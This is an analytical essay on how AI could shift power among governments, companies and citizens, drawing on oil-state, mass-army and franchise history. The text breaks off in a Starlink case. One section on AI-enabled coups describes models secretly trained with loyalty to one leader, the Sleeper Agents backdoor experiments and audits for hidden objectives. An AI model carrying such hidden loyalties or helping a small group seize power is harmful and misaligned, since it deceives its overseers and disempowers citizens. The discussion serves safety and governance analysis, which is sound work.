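In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) object to treating the relationship between states and companies as zero-sum. They distinguish four possible outcomes and give a case for each.

| | Makes the other stronger | Makes the other weaker |
|---|---|---|
| A government acts | The Trump administration repeals safety rules and promotes Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres | The European Union regulates online platforms and AI, and can fine companies that disobey |
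| A company acts | DeepSeek supplies AI to the Chinese state and censors its answers | Meta's platforms spread foreign propaganda during American elections |

The European fines can reach 6% of a large platform's annual turnover, or billions of euros for the biggest companies. DeepSeek, a start-up founded in 2023, has given China a model that competes with American ones despite US limits on chip exports. Government services and mass surveillance systems use the model, and it avoids subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

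The Meta case is the weakest. Russian operatives used Facebook to influence the 2016 election, but Meta didn't set out to help them, and Singh and Reuel admit that it is hard to tell whether such companies undermine states deliberately. They cite a study in which the Russian posts seemed to move betting odds towards Donald Trump, but betting odds reflect gamblers' expectations, not votes. Russia banned Facebook in 2022, when it became a nuisance to the government.

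Singh and Reuel define power as the ability of a state or a company to influence, constrain or enable the other. In the DeepSeek case, however, the Chinese government mainly gains power over Chinese citizens, whom the definition leaves out. A deal that strengthens both a government and a company may weaken people outside it.

A US plan reported in November 2026 is a good example of mixed motives. On the 15th, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration would name more than two dozen companies as AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, to help them compete with Chinese rivals abroad. Reuters could not verify the report, according to its summary in CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*.

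The next day the Commerce Department did announce something similar. It had chosen 33 groups of companies, from 78 applications, whose AI products American officials will promote to foreign buyers. According to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, 19 companies lead the groups, and selection brings government support but no contract. (The department now says "Super Intelligence" where it used to say "artificial intelligence", but it means today's products.)

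It is unclear whether these groups are the promised champions. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* uses the export programme's terms to describe the champions' benefits, while *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, treats the champions as a separate plan. ExecutiveGov's *Kratsios Cites US AI Adoption Initiatives at India Summit* (2026) reports that the official "National Champions Initiative", announced in February, is for companies from partner countries. The government's support is well documented, but the "champions" label for American companies still comes from unnamed sources.

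The selected groups get introductions to foreign officials, faster handling of export licences and priority access to federal financing, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*. Faster licensing is valuable only because companies need licences, and the department extended that requirement on the day it announced the groups. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that a new rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, which IT之家 lists as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

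Suppose a chipmaker has a $1 billion order from Malaysia and pays 5% interest on its debts. Waiting six months for an export licence would cost it about $25 million, and it might lose the customer to Huawei. The government can therefore reward a company without spending anything, or punish one by delaying its licence. In return, the companies give the government influence abroad. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a deal that lets Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips. Qatar will presumably want to stay on good terms with the country that supplies the next ones.

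The journalist Ben Smith (2025) wrote in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* that Trump had put "the full weight of the American state" behind the largest AI companies and was working to block attempts to restrain them. An official told Smith that Trump became more interested when he saw how much money these companies could invest.

None of this amounts to a merger yet. Governments have promoted Boeing and Airbus for decades, and both are still recognisably companies. The American government also had two disputes with Anthropic in 2026, first over military uses of its models and then over foreigners' access to them, which shows that the two still act separately. For the merger view to be right, the consequences of refusing the other must eventually become too serious for either side to accept. So far, we have only seen them become more serious.

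### Capture by a few people

In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet army, the KGB and the interior ministry tried to take over the country. They confined President Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because the troops they were counting on refused to storm the Russian parliament.

Tom Davidson doubts that AI will disempower everyone, but is much more worried that a few people will use it to disempower the rest. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how they could do so without relying on people who might refuse orders, as some did in the Soviet coup attempt. Those seizing power might be political leaders, military officers or the heads of AI companies. A president and a chief executive might also work together, because the president has legal authority and commands the army, while the chief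 executive controls the AI models.

The simplest method is to replace officials, soldiers and employees with AI systems loyal to one leader. A conventional plot needs many people, and any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist. If a plot needs $n$ people, and each independently has a chance $p$ of giving it away, the chance that nobody does is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each of a thousand people has a 1% chance of exposing the plot, it has about one chance in 23,000 of staying secret. With twenty people, it has an 82% chance. Real conspirators don't decide independently. One soldier's refusal encourages the next, which makes large plots even harder to hold together once somebody objects. Copies of one AI model, however, will tend to all obey or all refuse. This makes them very dangerous if they are loyal to a single person, but an unusually good safeguard if their developer has trained them to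 refuse.

A leader who openly demanded an army loyal only to himself would alarm people, so he might prefer a hidden loyalty. Someone with access to a model's training could make it secretly loyal to the leader while it behaved normally in every test. The armed forces would then install it themselves, believing it obeyed the constitution. Nobody would have to agree to a coup, because the people helping wouldn't know they were taking part in one. If the model later helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

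Nobody is known to have done this, but researchers have built harmless versions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Testers are unlikely to stumble on a well-chosen trigger. A six-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words would have $10^{24}$ possibilities, and checking a billion a second would take about 30 million years.

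Auditors can do better by looking inside the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden goal. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, did not. But the goal was to get high scores from the system that rated the model's answers, and the researchers didn't try as hard to hide it as a plotter would.

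The last method requires exclusive access to the best AI, but no special loyalty. A handful of people might have a model far ahead of the public ones and run a million copies of it to plan strategy, hack into government networks and design weapons, work for which they would previously have needed to recruit thousands of experts. Their opponents would be relying on weaker models and might not know that the better one existed. A company's own safety team might not know either, if the project was secret enough.

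Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including the people who run the company or the country. They recommend independent audits to check models for hidden loyalties, and security strict enough that no insider can alter a model unnoticed. Companies would have to disclose what their best models can do and share access with several institutions that could check one another. Armed forces would avoid depending on a single supplier, and no one person would control enough military AI to overpower the rest.

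Some of these safeguards conflict with other aims. Wider access makes a coup harder but could help terrorists, so access would have to go to legislatures, courts and rival companies rather than to everyone. An army will want a model that can plan an attack on a capital city, but that model could also plan an attack on the army's own capital. The model would have to judge whether the order was lawful, perhaps relying on the word of the officer giving it.

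A sceptic can reply that the plotters need both a large lead and a very obedient AI. If three companies have similar models, a plotter at one of them faces two capable opponents. If the AI is less obedient than he thinks, he will have removed the people who might have stopped it, and the AI may end up with the power he seized. These are good reasons to expect many attempts to fail, but they are less reassuring if only one has to succeed.

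### Institutions that keep their names

People can lose control of an institution they formally run without anyone plotting to take it from them. In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how the handling of student grants and traffic fines had changed. Officials had once dealt with each case and could use their judgment. By then software settled most cases, and the people who designed it had the discretion that officials used to have.

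Judges can be in a similar position. The state-owned British Post Office used accounting software called Horizon, supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu. The software falsely reported that money was missing from local branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran those branches, largely based on its figures. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, which the defendants had no easy way to get. In many cases, the software's figures effectively determined the verdicts that juries and magistrates gave.

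With more capable AI, the same thing could happen throughout a government. Suppose the benefits office stops Bridget's payments by mistake. She appeals to a tribunal, where a judge relies on an AI summary of her case. She also writes to her MP, whose assistant asks another AI system whether her complaint is justified. A human signs every letter she receives, but if all three offices rent their AI systems from the same developer, the same model may have assessed her case each time.

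The developer's own managers might be no better informed. If they used the model to draft their contract with the benefits office, and the office used it to check the contract, the two people who signed for the company and the state would not have negotiated the agreement themselves. Singh and Reuel suggest how a government could get into this position. They write that a company that helps with surveillance strengthens the state at first, but the state may come to depend on the technology to keep governing.

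This is gradual disempowerment as it would look from inside governments and companies. It would make the contest between them matter much less, because a minister could nationalise the developer and still receive the same advice from the same model.

However, officials can still use formal powers that seem ceremonial. In 1975 the Governor-General of Australia, whose role most people thought ceremonial, dismissed the elected prime minister, Gough Whitlam. People also overruled the machine in the Horizon case, when Parliament quashed the convictions of hundreds of branch managers in 2024. But that took many years, and it depended on campaigners, journalists and judges who could eventually understand what was wrong with an accounting program. A superintelligence would be harder to understand, and it would probably be right much more often, so people would have less reason to check it.

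### Staying in the narrow corridor

Bullock, Hammond and Krier hope to avoid both a despotic state and an absent one by borrowing an idea from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The book argues that people are free only where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to control the state. If the state becomes more capable, citizens need to become better organised, and the other way round. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in place.

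*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI to quantify this for several countries. It scores the Democratic Republic of the Congo at about 3.2 for both state and society, which fits the book's description of an absent state. Colombia gets 5.7 for the state and 6.4 for society. The book calls Colombia a "Paper Leviathan", a state with the outward form of a government but little capacity to govern. The scores warrant some caution because the study seems to place the Congolese dictator Mobutu before independence in 1960, although he seized power in 1965.

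AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Bullock, Hammond and Krier examine this danger at three levels: officials' individual decisions, the organisation of whole agencies, and the elections and consultations through which citizens influence both. They recommend technical safeguards, agencies in which people keep real oversight of AI, and regulation that can adapt as the technology changes. If the tax office gets an AI auditor, for example, taxpayers and courts should be able to challenge its findings.

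The main objection is that a merger would make it harder to separate the state from society, the two forces that are supposed to balance each other. An AI company acts as part of society when it refuses a government's request, but as part of the state when it runs the government's surveillance. A country with an efficient government and excellent private companies could appear to be well inside the corridor even if ordinary citizens had no control over either. Citizens would also have to build up their own power much faster than before to keep up, and the recommendations don't explain how they could do this if nobody needed their work.

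### Shares for everyone, or a project run by governments

Another way to prevent a merger is to give so many people a stake in the AI companies that no single government can absorb them. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom suggests leaving development to companies whose shares anyone in the world may buy. The host government would set safety rules, and the companies would need stronger internal governance than usual. He compares this with a national project like the Manhattan Project and with international projects modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. He presents his model as imperfect but more inclusive than a national project, and easier to start soon than an international one because it relies on existing company law and stock markets.

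| | Open global investment | International public project |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Anyone who buys shares | Member governments |
| Votes | In proportion to shares, unless the company's rules differ | One per country, if it copies CERN |
| Who benefits | Shareholders, and governments through tax | Whoever the members agree on |
| Time needed to start | Short | Probably years |

Foreign shareholders would have a reason to want the leading company to succeed. If Chinese investors owned a tenth of an American developer, bombing its data centre would cost them money. Foreign ownership might calm a mild rivalry, but it would hardly reassure a government that believed the finished system would leave it defenceless, because the dividends would be no use if the country were conquered.

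The strongest objection is that shares can't protect foreigners from the host government. In June 2026, the US government barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's two newest models, and it could have barred a foreign shareholder just as easily. A company could spread its data centres over several countries, or governments could promise investors compensation by treaty, but a government prepared to seize a superintelligence would probably not be deterred by a lawsuit.

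The model also gives most influence to people who are already rich. If one company were worth $1.4 trillion, an equal share for everyone alive would be about $170, but shares wouldn't be equal. Millionaires make up less than 2% of the world's adults and own nearly half of its personal wealth. Even large shareholders may have little say, because founders can keep shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta with roughly 13% of its shares. Governments could buy shares for their citizens, as some sovereign wealth funds might, but the poorest countries would have the least money to do this.

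An international public project would do better on this point. At CERN, richer countries pay more, but each member state has one vote. CERN has no shareholders who need a profit, and scientists from every member country can see what the others are doing. Such a project could also refuse any one government's demands more easily than a private company could.

An international superintelligence project modeled on CERN would be slow to set up. The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in December 1949, and CERN's first accelerator started up in 1957. CERN's founding treaty also rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, which made it easier for governments to trust one another. A superintelligence project could not make these promises as easily, because its main result might be usable as a weapon. A single project with no rivals would also be an attractive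 target for takeover by a small group inside it or by the country hosting its computers.

Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites, combined elements of both models. Governments founded it in 1964, but members held shares, and the American member, a company called Comsat, began with 61%. The other members accepted this because the United States had the rockets. A new agreement in 1973 limited any member to 40% of the votes. By then other countries had some prospect of launching their own satellites, so they could bargain. Countries that joined a superintelligence project as junior partners might never get a chance to renegotiate.

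## Whether governments serve people only because they need them

Citizens may owe their rights to bargaining power, much as Intelsat's smaller members used theirs to win better terms. The pessimistic view of the human role assumes that governments look after people largely because they need them as taxpayers and soldiers, and fear them as rebels. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the importance of this need is hard to recognise, because nobody has ever seen a society whose government didn't need its people.

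Some governments have needed people less than others because they got their revenue from oil, had replaced infantry with missiles, or had little reason to fear a revolt. If governments serve people only because they need them, people should have had less influence in those places and periods.

### States that live on oil

The usual definition of a rentier state comes from the Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi's *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987). A rentier economy relies mainly on rent from abroad, which only a small part of the population helps to produce, and in a rentier state the government receives most of that rent. In the Arab oil states of the time, oil supplied more than 90% of government revenue but employed only 2 to 3% of workers.

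Such a government has to spend money on its citizens rather than collect it from them. Kuwait bought land from prominent families at prices that had little to do with its market value. It also reserved shares in new companies for each citizen, and those who didn't want the shares sold their right to buy them, using their citizenship certificates as proof. Citizens without other work could usually get a government job. Beblawi argues that people who pay virtually no tax demand much less say in politics. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) calls the result an "authoritarian bargain", in which citizens get jobs, welfare and security and stay out of politics.

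A state funded by AI would fit this definition only partly. Beblawi insists that the rent come from abroad, because rent paid at home depends on a productive domestic economy. The American government would collect much of its AI revenue from companies that sell to Americans. But it would still fit the part of the definition that matters most for the premise, because a few people and their machines would produce the wealth and everyone else would only spend it.

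### Whether oil prevents democracy

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross, was the first careful test of the idea with statistics from around the world. Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10 for democracy and compared the score with the value of its fuel exports five years earlier, as a share of GDP. He allowed for income, religion, OECD membership and the government's earlier score. Fuel exports lowered the score of a country as dependent on them as Kuwait or Nigeria by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect, which the theory predicts because farming employs many people and pays the state little rent.

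The harm was greatest in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers oil worth $10 billion a year. The model predicted a loss of 0.93 points after five years if its people earned $800 a year each, but only 0.16 if they earned $8,000.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They suspected that something else about the oil countries, such as their history, explained both their reliance on oil and their lack of democracy. So they compared each country with itself over time, using records going back as far as 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Another 19 became more democratic as it rose, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Across 163 countries, more oil income went with slightly more democracy.

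Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using Haber and Menaldo's own data. Leaving out some refinements, one equation can represent all three studies:

$$D_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta\,O_{it} + \delta\,(O_{it} \times P_t) + \text{controls}$$

Here $D_{it}$ is country $i$'s level of democracy in year $t$, and $O_{it}$ is its earlier oil income. The term $\alpha_i$ covers permanent differences between countries, and $\gamma_t$ covers changes that affect the whole world in a given year. $P_t$ is 0 up to 1980 and 1 afterwards, so $\delta$ shows whether the effect of oil changed around then.

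Ross's first study left out $\alpha_i$ and $\delta$. He reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he added $\alpha_i$. Haber and Menaldo included $\alpha_i$ but assumed that oil had the same effect in 1900 as in 2000. Andersen and Ross included both terms and found that oil had held back democracy only since about 1980. The yearly chance of a transition to democracy shows the change:

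| Period | Countries without significant oil | Countries with oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the last two rates, a dictatorship without oil has a 53% chance of becoming democratic within twenty years, and one with oil has a 27% chance. The largest producers became democratic at a rate of 0.74% a year, which gives a 14% chance over twenty years.

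Andersen and Ross also object to judging oil countries only by their own past. Many of these countries became a little more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more, so oil could still have held democracy back. Haber and Menaldo did compare oil producers with their neighbours, but they assumed that the effect of oil stayed the same over time.

The proposed reason for the change is that governments took over the oil money. Until the 1960s a few Western companies, nicknamed the Seven Sisters, kept much of the profit. By one estimate, governments' share rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974, as they renegotiated contracts and nationalised the companies' property. Andersen and Ross say they can't prove this was the cause. Foreign protection may also have helped some rulers. In January 1980 President Carter declared that the United States would use force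 if an outside power tried to take control of the Persian Gulf. But protection of the Gulf wouldn't explain why oil helped dictators in Africa.

There are also exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it. Dunning argues that the rich had less to fear from democracy because voters could spend oil money instead of taxing them. But if the money came from AI companies, their owners would still have reason to fear democracy, because they would be the people voters wanted to tax.

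The most defensible conclusion is that oil has helped dictators stay in power ever since governments gained control of it. Ross (2013) considers the evidence for this robust in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review of later research. But oil is only one influence among many. By Andersen and Ross's most generous estimate, it explained about 4.5% of the changes in democracy scores even in the authoritarian producers.

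It is less clear that oil had this effect because rulers no longer needed taxpayers. When Ross controlled for revenue from personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. The link between taxes and democracy also faded within two or three years. Government spending accounted for about 7% of the effect and military spending for 6%. These tests are crude, but they leave most of the effect unexplained. Oil money may help a ruler mainly by paying for supporters and police, which even a ruler who needed taxpayers would want.

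If AI resembles oil, it matters who receives the profits. Andersen and Ross found no clear harm to democracy from oil in the period when companies kept most of the money. That would be a reason for caution about letting a government collect AI profits directly, even to pay its citizens a dividend. But the comparison is weak, because the oil companies were mostly foreign and few countries produced much oil then. A domestic AI company that kept its profits could also use them to influence politics.

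### Norway, Alaska and the Gulf

Andersen and Ross report that, on average, oil has no effect on countries that are already democracies. Norway, the usual example, had elected its parliament for generations before oil companies found the Ekofisk field in 1969. Its government taxes oil profits at 78%, invests most of the proceeds abroad through a fund, and tries to spend only the fund's expected return, about 3% of its value a year.

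| | Norway | Alaska | Gulf monarchies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government when oil money arrived | Elected parliament | Elected state government | Ruling families |
| Tax on citizens' wages | High | Federal only, since 1980 | Little or none |
| Who does most private-sector work | Residents with a vote | Residents with a vote | Migrants without a vote |
| What citizens get from oil | Part of the cost of public services | A yearly dividend, and services | Government jobs, subsidies and services |
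| Whether voters can replace the government | Yes | Yes | No |

Norway is a weaker test than it seems, because its government still needs its people. The oil fund pays for roughly a fifth to a quarter of public spending, and taxes on work and consumption pay for much of the rest. According to Ross, fuel exports were worth 13% of GDP in Norway and 46% in Kuwait in 1995.

Alaska depended on oil much more heavily. For decades oil supplied most of the state government's general revenue, and in 1980 the state abolished its income tax. Elections continued. When oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend from about $2,050 per person to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Two years later Alaskans elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full payment, but the legislature would not fund all of it. Voters could therefore punish politicians for a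 cut but could not reverse it. The American constitution also protected them, as did a federal government that still collected income tax from them and other Americans.

The Gulf monarchies come closest to needing no taxpayers. Their citizens cannot vote out their rulers, but most live comfortably. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of extra spending, and Kuwait gave each citizen 1,000 dinars (then worth around $3,500) and more than a year of free staple food. Beblawi's theory can explain why the rulers had so much to give, but they probably gave it because they still feared their people.

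The Gulf's migrant workers are needed but have little power. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners. They build the towers and clean the offices, but the government can deport them, and many need a local sponsor to work there. Citizens get far more from the state, though the economy depends much less on their work.

### Whether rights shrank with armies

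War gave rulers another reason to need their subjects. The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote of Europe in 1975 that "war made the state, and the state made war." As he explained in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), a ruler who wanted to fight needed men, money and supplies, and the people who had them could resist. Rulers often had to bargain, so they summoned parliaments, recognised rights and, much later, offered benefits such as pensions. Tilly knew that some rulers managed without these bargains. Russia's tsars, for example, raised enormous armies by having landlords send serfs.

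Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied why armies grew and shrank in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), using data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Railways let governments move and feed far more soldiers in the nineteenth century. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could hit distant targets precisely made huge armies less useful. The three researchers found little evidence that the French Revolution was the turning point, although historians often credit it with creating the mass army.

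If missiles made mass armies unnecessary, as this explanation holds, the end of the mass army is a useful test of the premise. Any later loss of rights could then be a result of governments no longer needing soldiers. If governments had instead sent soldiers home because citizens had already lost influence, we couldn't tell which change caused the other.

Voting rights did not shrink as governments came to need fewer soldiers. The American armed forces had about 12 million members in 1945, almost 9% of the population, and have about 1.3 million now, or 0.4%. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because campaigners argued that anyone old enough to be drafted was old enough to vote. The voting age stayed at 18 after the draft ended in 1973. Britain stopped calling up young men in 1960 and gave 18-year-olds the vote in 1969.

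Taxes on the rich did eventually fall. Scheve and Stasavage have argued elsewhere that mass armies led to heavy taxes on wealth, because people thought that those who stayed at home and profited from a war should pay for it. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, and reached 94% in the Second World War. It was still 70% in 1980, but fell to 28% by 1988 and is now 37%. This fits the premise quite well, though the tax cuts had other causes too, such as the belief that high rates were slowing growth. Perhaps people lose the benefits that any new government can change, but keep rights that are hard to repeal.

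Mass armies did not reliably bring rights either. The Soviet Union mobilised around 34 million people in the Second World War without giving them a free election. Swiss women, who have never been conscripted, did not get the vote in federal elections until 1971, but they have kept it since. Every country that shrank its army in the twentieth century still needed its former soldiers as workers and taxpayers.

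### Why the rich gave other people the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites let poorer men vote because they feared revolution, even though the new voters would probably tax them. In their account, a promise of money would not have satisfied the poor, because they could threaten revolution only at times and the rich could break the promise once the danger had passed. The vote was a more credible promise because it let the poor set taxes even when there was no threat of revolution.

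Suppose a revolution would leave each poor family £30 a year better off for good. The rich offer £50 a year to prevent it, but everyone knows the rich will pay only in years when a revolt is possible. If a revolt is possible four years in five, the families can expect £40 a year on average, so they accept. If it is possible only one year in ten, they can expect just £5, and they will revolt unless they get the vote. Surprisingly, then, the rich have to share power when the threat is rare. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why imperial Germany, which had a strong and permanent workers' movement, could offer social insurance instead of real democracy.

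Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested the theory in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), using European data from 1820 to 1938. They measured the threat of revolution by revolutionary events in other countries rather than riots at home, because people may riot when they already expect a reform. They found that governments were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events abroad. But such events can also spread democratic ideas, so fear may not be the whole explanation.

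*Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Raphaël Franck, 2015) illustrates this fear with a single reform, the Great Reform Act. It counts the Swing riots, in which English farm labourers smashed threshing machines in 1830 and 1831, within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. Where there had been more riots, voters elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The new parliament passed the Act the next year.

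Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offer a different explanation in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004). They argue that many of the rich wanted a larger electorate because it would give them better government. When few people can vote, a politician can win by handing out favours. With many voters, the favours become too small to win anyone over, so politicians compete by offering things that everyone can use.

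Suppose a town has £1 million to spend on sewers, which would be worth £50 to each voter. A politician could instead divide the money among a bare majority. With a budget $B$ and $N$ voters, the sewers win more votes if their value to each voter, $v$, satisfies

$$v > \frac{B}{N/2}$$

In a town with 2,000 voters, the politician can offer about £1,000 to each member of the majority, so he doesn't build sewers. With 100,000 voters he can offer only £20 each, and building sewers wins him more votes. Lizzeri and Persico point out that Victorian cities badly needed clean water and drains, and that local governments spent much more on them after the reforms. People who already had the vote also had reason to want this spending, since they too were dying of cholera.

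Each explanation could be true of some reforms. Serious riots preceded Britain's Reform Act of 1832, but New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without any prospect of a revolution by women.

The rival account may be no more reassuring about AI. The Victorian rich could not easily protect themselves from cholera while their neighbours drank dirty water. The owner of a superintelligence might be able to buy clean air, private medicine and guards, and so have little reason to want an honest government for everyone else.

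Acemoglu and Robinson's account also gives some reason for hope. The vote was a valuable concession because it would go on protecting people after they stopped being dangerous, and in several countries it has done so for more than a century. But the rich could always try to take it back by force, as they sometimes did in Latin America. Replacing soldiers with obedient machines would make that easier, even where the poor won the vote long ago.

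### How far the history applies to AI

In all these cases, governments stopped needing people in one way but still needed them in others. Norway can fund its government partly with oil money because Norwegians do the other work. The United States can fight without conscripts but still needs people to build its weapons and pay for them. Even a Gulf monarch who collects no income tax depends on officials to spend his money and soldiers to guard his palace.

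Those soldiers may be the most important part of the analogy. In 2011 Bahrain's rulers put down mass protests with the help of troops from Saudi Arabia and police from the Emirates. Their own security forces included many recruits from Pakistan and other countries, who had few ties to the protesters. Foreign recruits are only partly comparable to machines, since they want wages and can go home. But their use suggests that rulers already value a force that is less likely to sympathise with protesters.

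Oil revenue also fluctuates. Ross cites research on Jordan, where a fall in foreign aid and remittances increased pressure for political representation in the 1980s. A government that relied on AI might never face a long shortfall that forced it to ask its citizens for help. AI could also do the work of the tax inspectors and police whom an oil-funded government still has to hire.

On the other hand, many of the countries AI would reach first are already rich democracies, and oil did the least harm in countries like these. They have courts, parties and voters with long experience of using them. Such institutions can still fail, as they did in Venezuela, which was an oil-rich democracy for four decades before Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro dismantled its institutions, helped by oil money for much of their rule.

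The historical evidence therefore supports the claim that people are safer when a government needs them. It counts against the stronger claim that need is their only protection, because voters in several countries kept their rights after their governments stopped needing them for one purpose. There is no precedent for a government losing all of its reasons to need people at once.

### Evidence to look for as AI spreads

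If employers replace many workers, researchers could start to test the premise directly.

| Where to look | Evidence for the premise | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public spending | Governments that lose the most wage tax also cut schools and health care the most | They keep spending, although AI profits now pay for it |
| Protest | Governments with automated police concede less to protests of the same size | Their concessions still depend on courts and elections |
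| The vote | Parties restrict the vote of people who live on benefits | Voters without jobs can still remove a government |
| The Gulf | Rulers who automate their security forces then cut citizens' benefits | Benefits survive although the rulers have less to fear |

Restrictions on the vote would be especially strong evidence. A politician who proposed limiting the vote to people who contribute to public funds, for example, would be basing policy on the premise. Britain had a similar restriction until 1918, when men who received poor relief could lose their vote. Under that rule, Bridget, who now lives on benefits, might have lost hers despite decades of paying tax.

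The argument over oil shows why such evidence has to be read carefully. To judge how automation had affected a country's citizens, researchers would have to compare it with similar countries that had automated less. Finding that its citizens were slightly better off than before would not be enough, because AI might have made every country richer. Researchers would also have to wait, since spending can change in a year but constitutions usually take much longer. In the oil data, the estimated effect was almost five times as large over five years as over one.

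The Gulf monarchies may provide the earliest evidence of how rulers behave when they need almost no one. They already need little tax from their citizens, and they are buying advanced AI chips in large numbers. If they also automate their police and armies, the next large protests there will show whether the rulers still feel they have to pay their citizens to keep the peace.

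## Who has prevailed when governments and powerful companies clashed

A ruler who automated his police would need fewer people, but he would still need the company that built the machines. Governments have clashed before with companies they depended on. We can compare these cases by what each side controlled and threatened, who gave way, and how long it took.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 to trade with Asia, came closer than any other company to being a state. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and by 1803 it had an army of about 200,000 men, larger than Britain's own.

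The East India Company depended on Parliament for its charter and, when it ran short of cash in 1772, for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and the next year named the officials who would govern Bengal. In 1783 the Company campaigned against a bill that would have put commissioners in charge of it. King George III had the House of Lords reject the bill and then dismissed the government. Parliament passed a milder law in 1784. It ended the Company's monopoly of Indian trade in 1813 and made the Company stop trading in 1833. After the rebellion of 1857, which began among the Company's own Indian soldiers, Parliament transferred its territories and army to the Crown.

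Britain took 85 years from its first controls on the East India Company to take it over, but the Company never turned its army on Britain. Its directors and shareholders lived in Britain, and its British officers expected to retire there. Many members of Parliament owned its shares, which gave them a reason to move slowly against it.

Even in 1858 the Crown kept most of the organisation. The last governor-general became the first viceroy, and the Company's directors chose seven of the fifteen members of the new council that advised the minister. The European soldiers were harder to keep. Many objected to being transferred without a new enlistment bounty, and about 10,000 took their discharge. The people of Bengal had not chosen to be ruled by either the Company or the Crown.

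### Ant Group

In November 2020, China's government stopped Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history. Ant ran Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users, and had arranged some 2 trillion yuan in loans, with banks and investors providing about 98% of the money. On 24 October, Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, accused China's regulators of stifling innovation. They summoned him on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale, two days before trading was due to begin.

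Ma did not resist. He gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and that July regulators fined the company almost $1 billion. Ant then offered to buy back shares at a price that valued it at about $79 billion, a quarter of what investors had expected in 2020. The regulators had reasons to act other than Ma's speech, since banks bore most of the risk on loans that Ant selected.

Millions of Chinese shoppers relied on Alipay, but Ant could hardly threaten to shut it down, because its managers lived in China and the police could have arrested anyone who switched the app off. The government was able to punish the owner while the staff kept the service running. It later wanted entrepreneurs' help, though, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Jack Ma to a meeting where Xi encouraged private companies to invest.

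### Starlink

Ukraine had much less leverage over Elon Musk's SpaceX. Two days after Russia invaded in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Musk for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and Musk switched it on within hours. Ukraine's army soon relied on it to fly drones and direct artillery. When Musk refused to extend coverage to Crimea, Ukraine could not order SpaceX, an American company, to do so, and no other network could replace Starlink.

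The American government had more influence, but mostly as a customer. In October 2022 Musk said SpaceX could not pay for Ukraine's service indefinitely, then promised the next day to keep funding it. By June 2023 the Pentagon had signed a contract to buy the service, so it no longer depended on his willingness to fund it.

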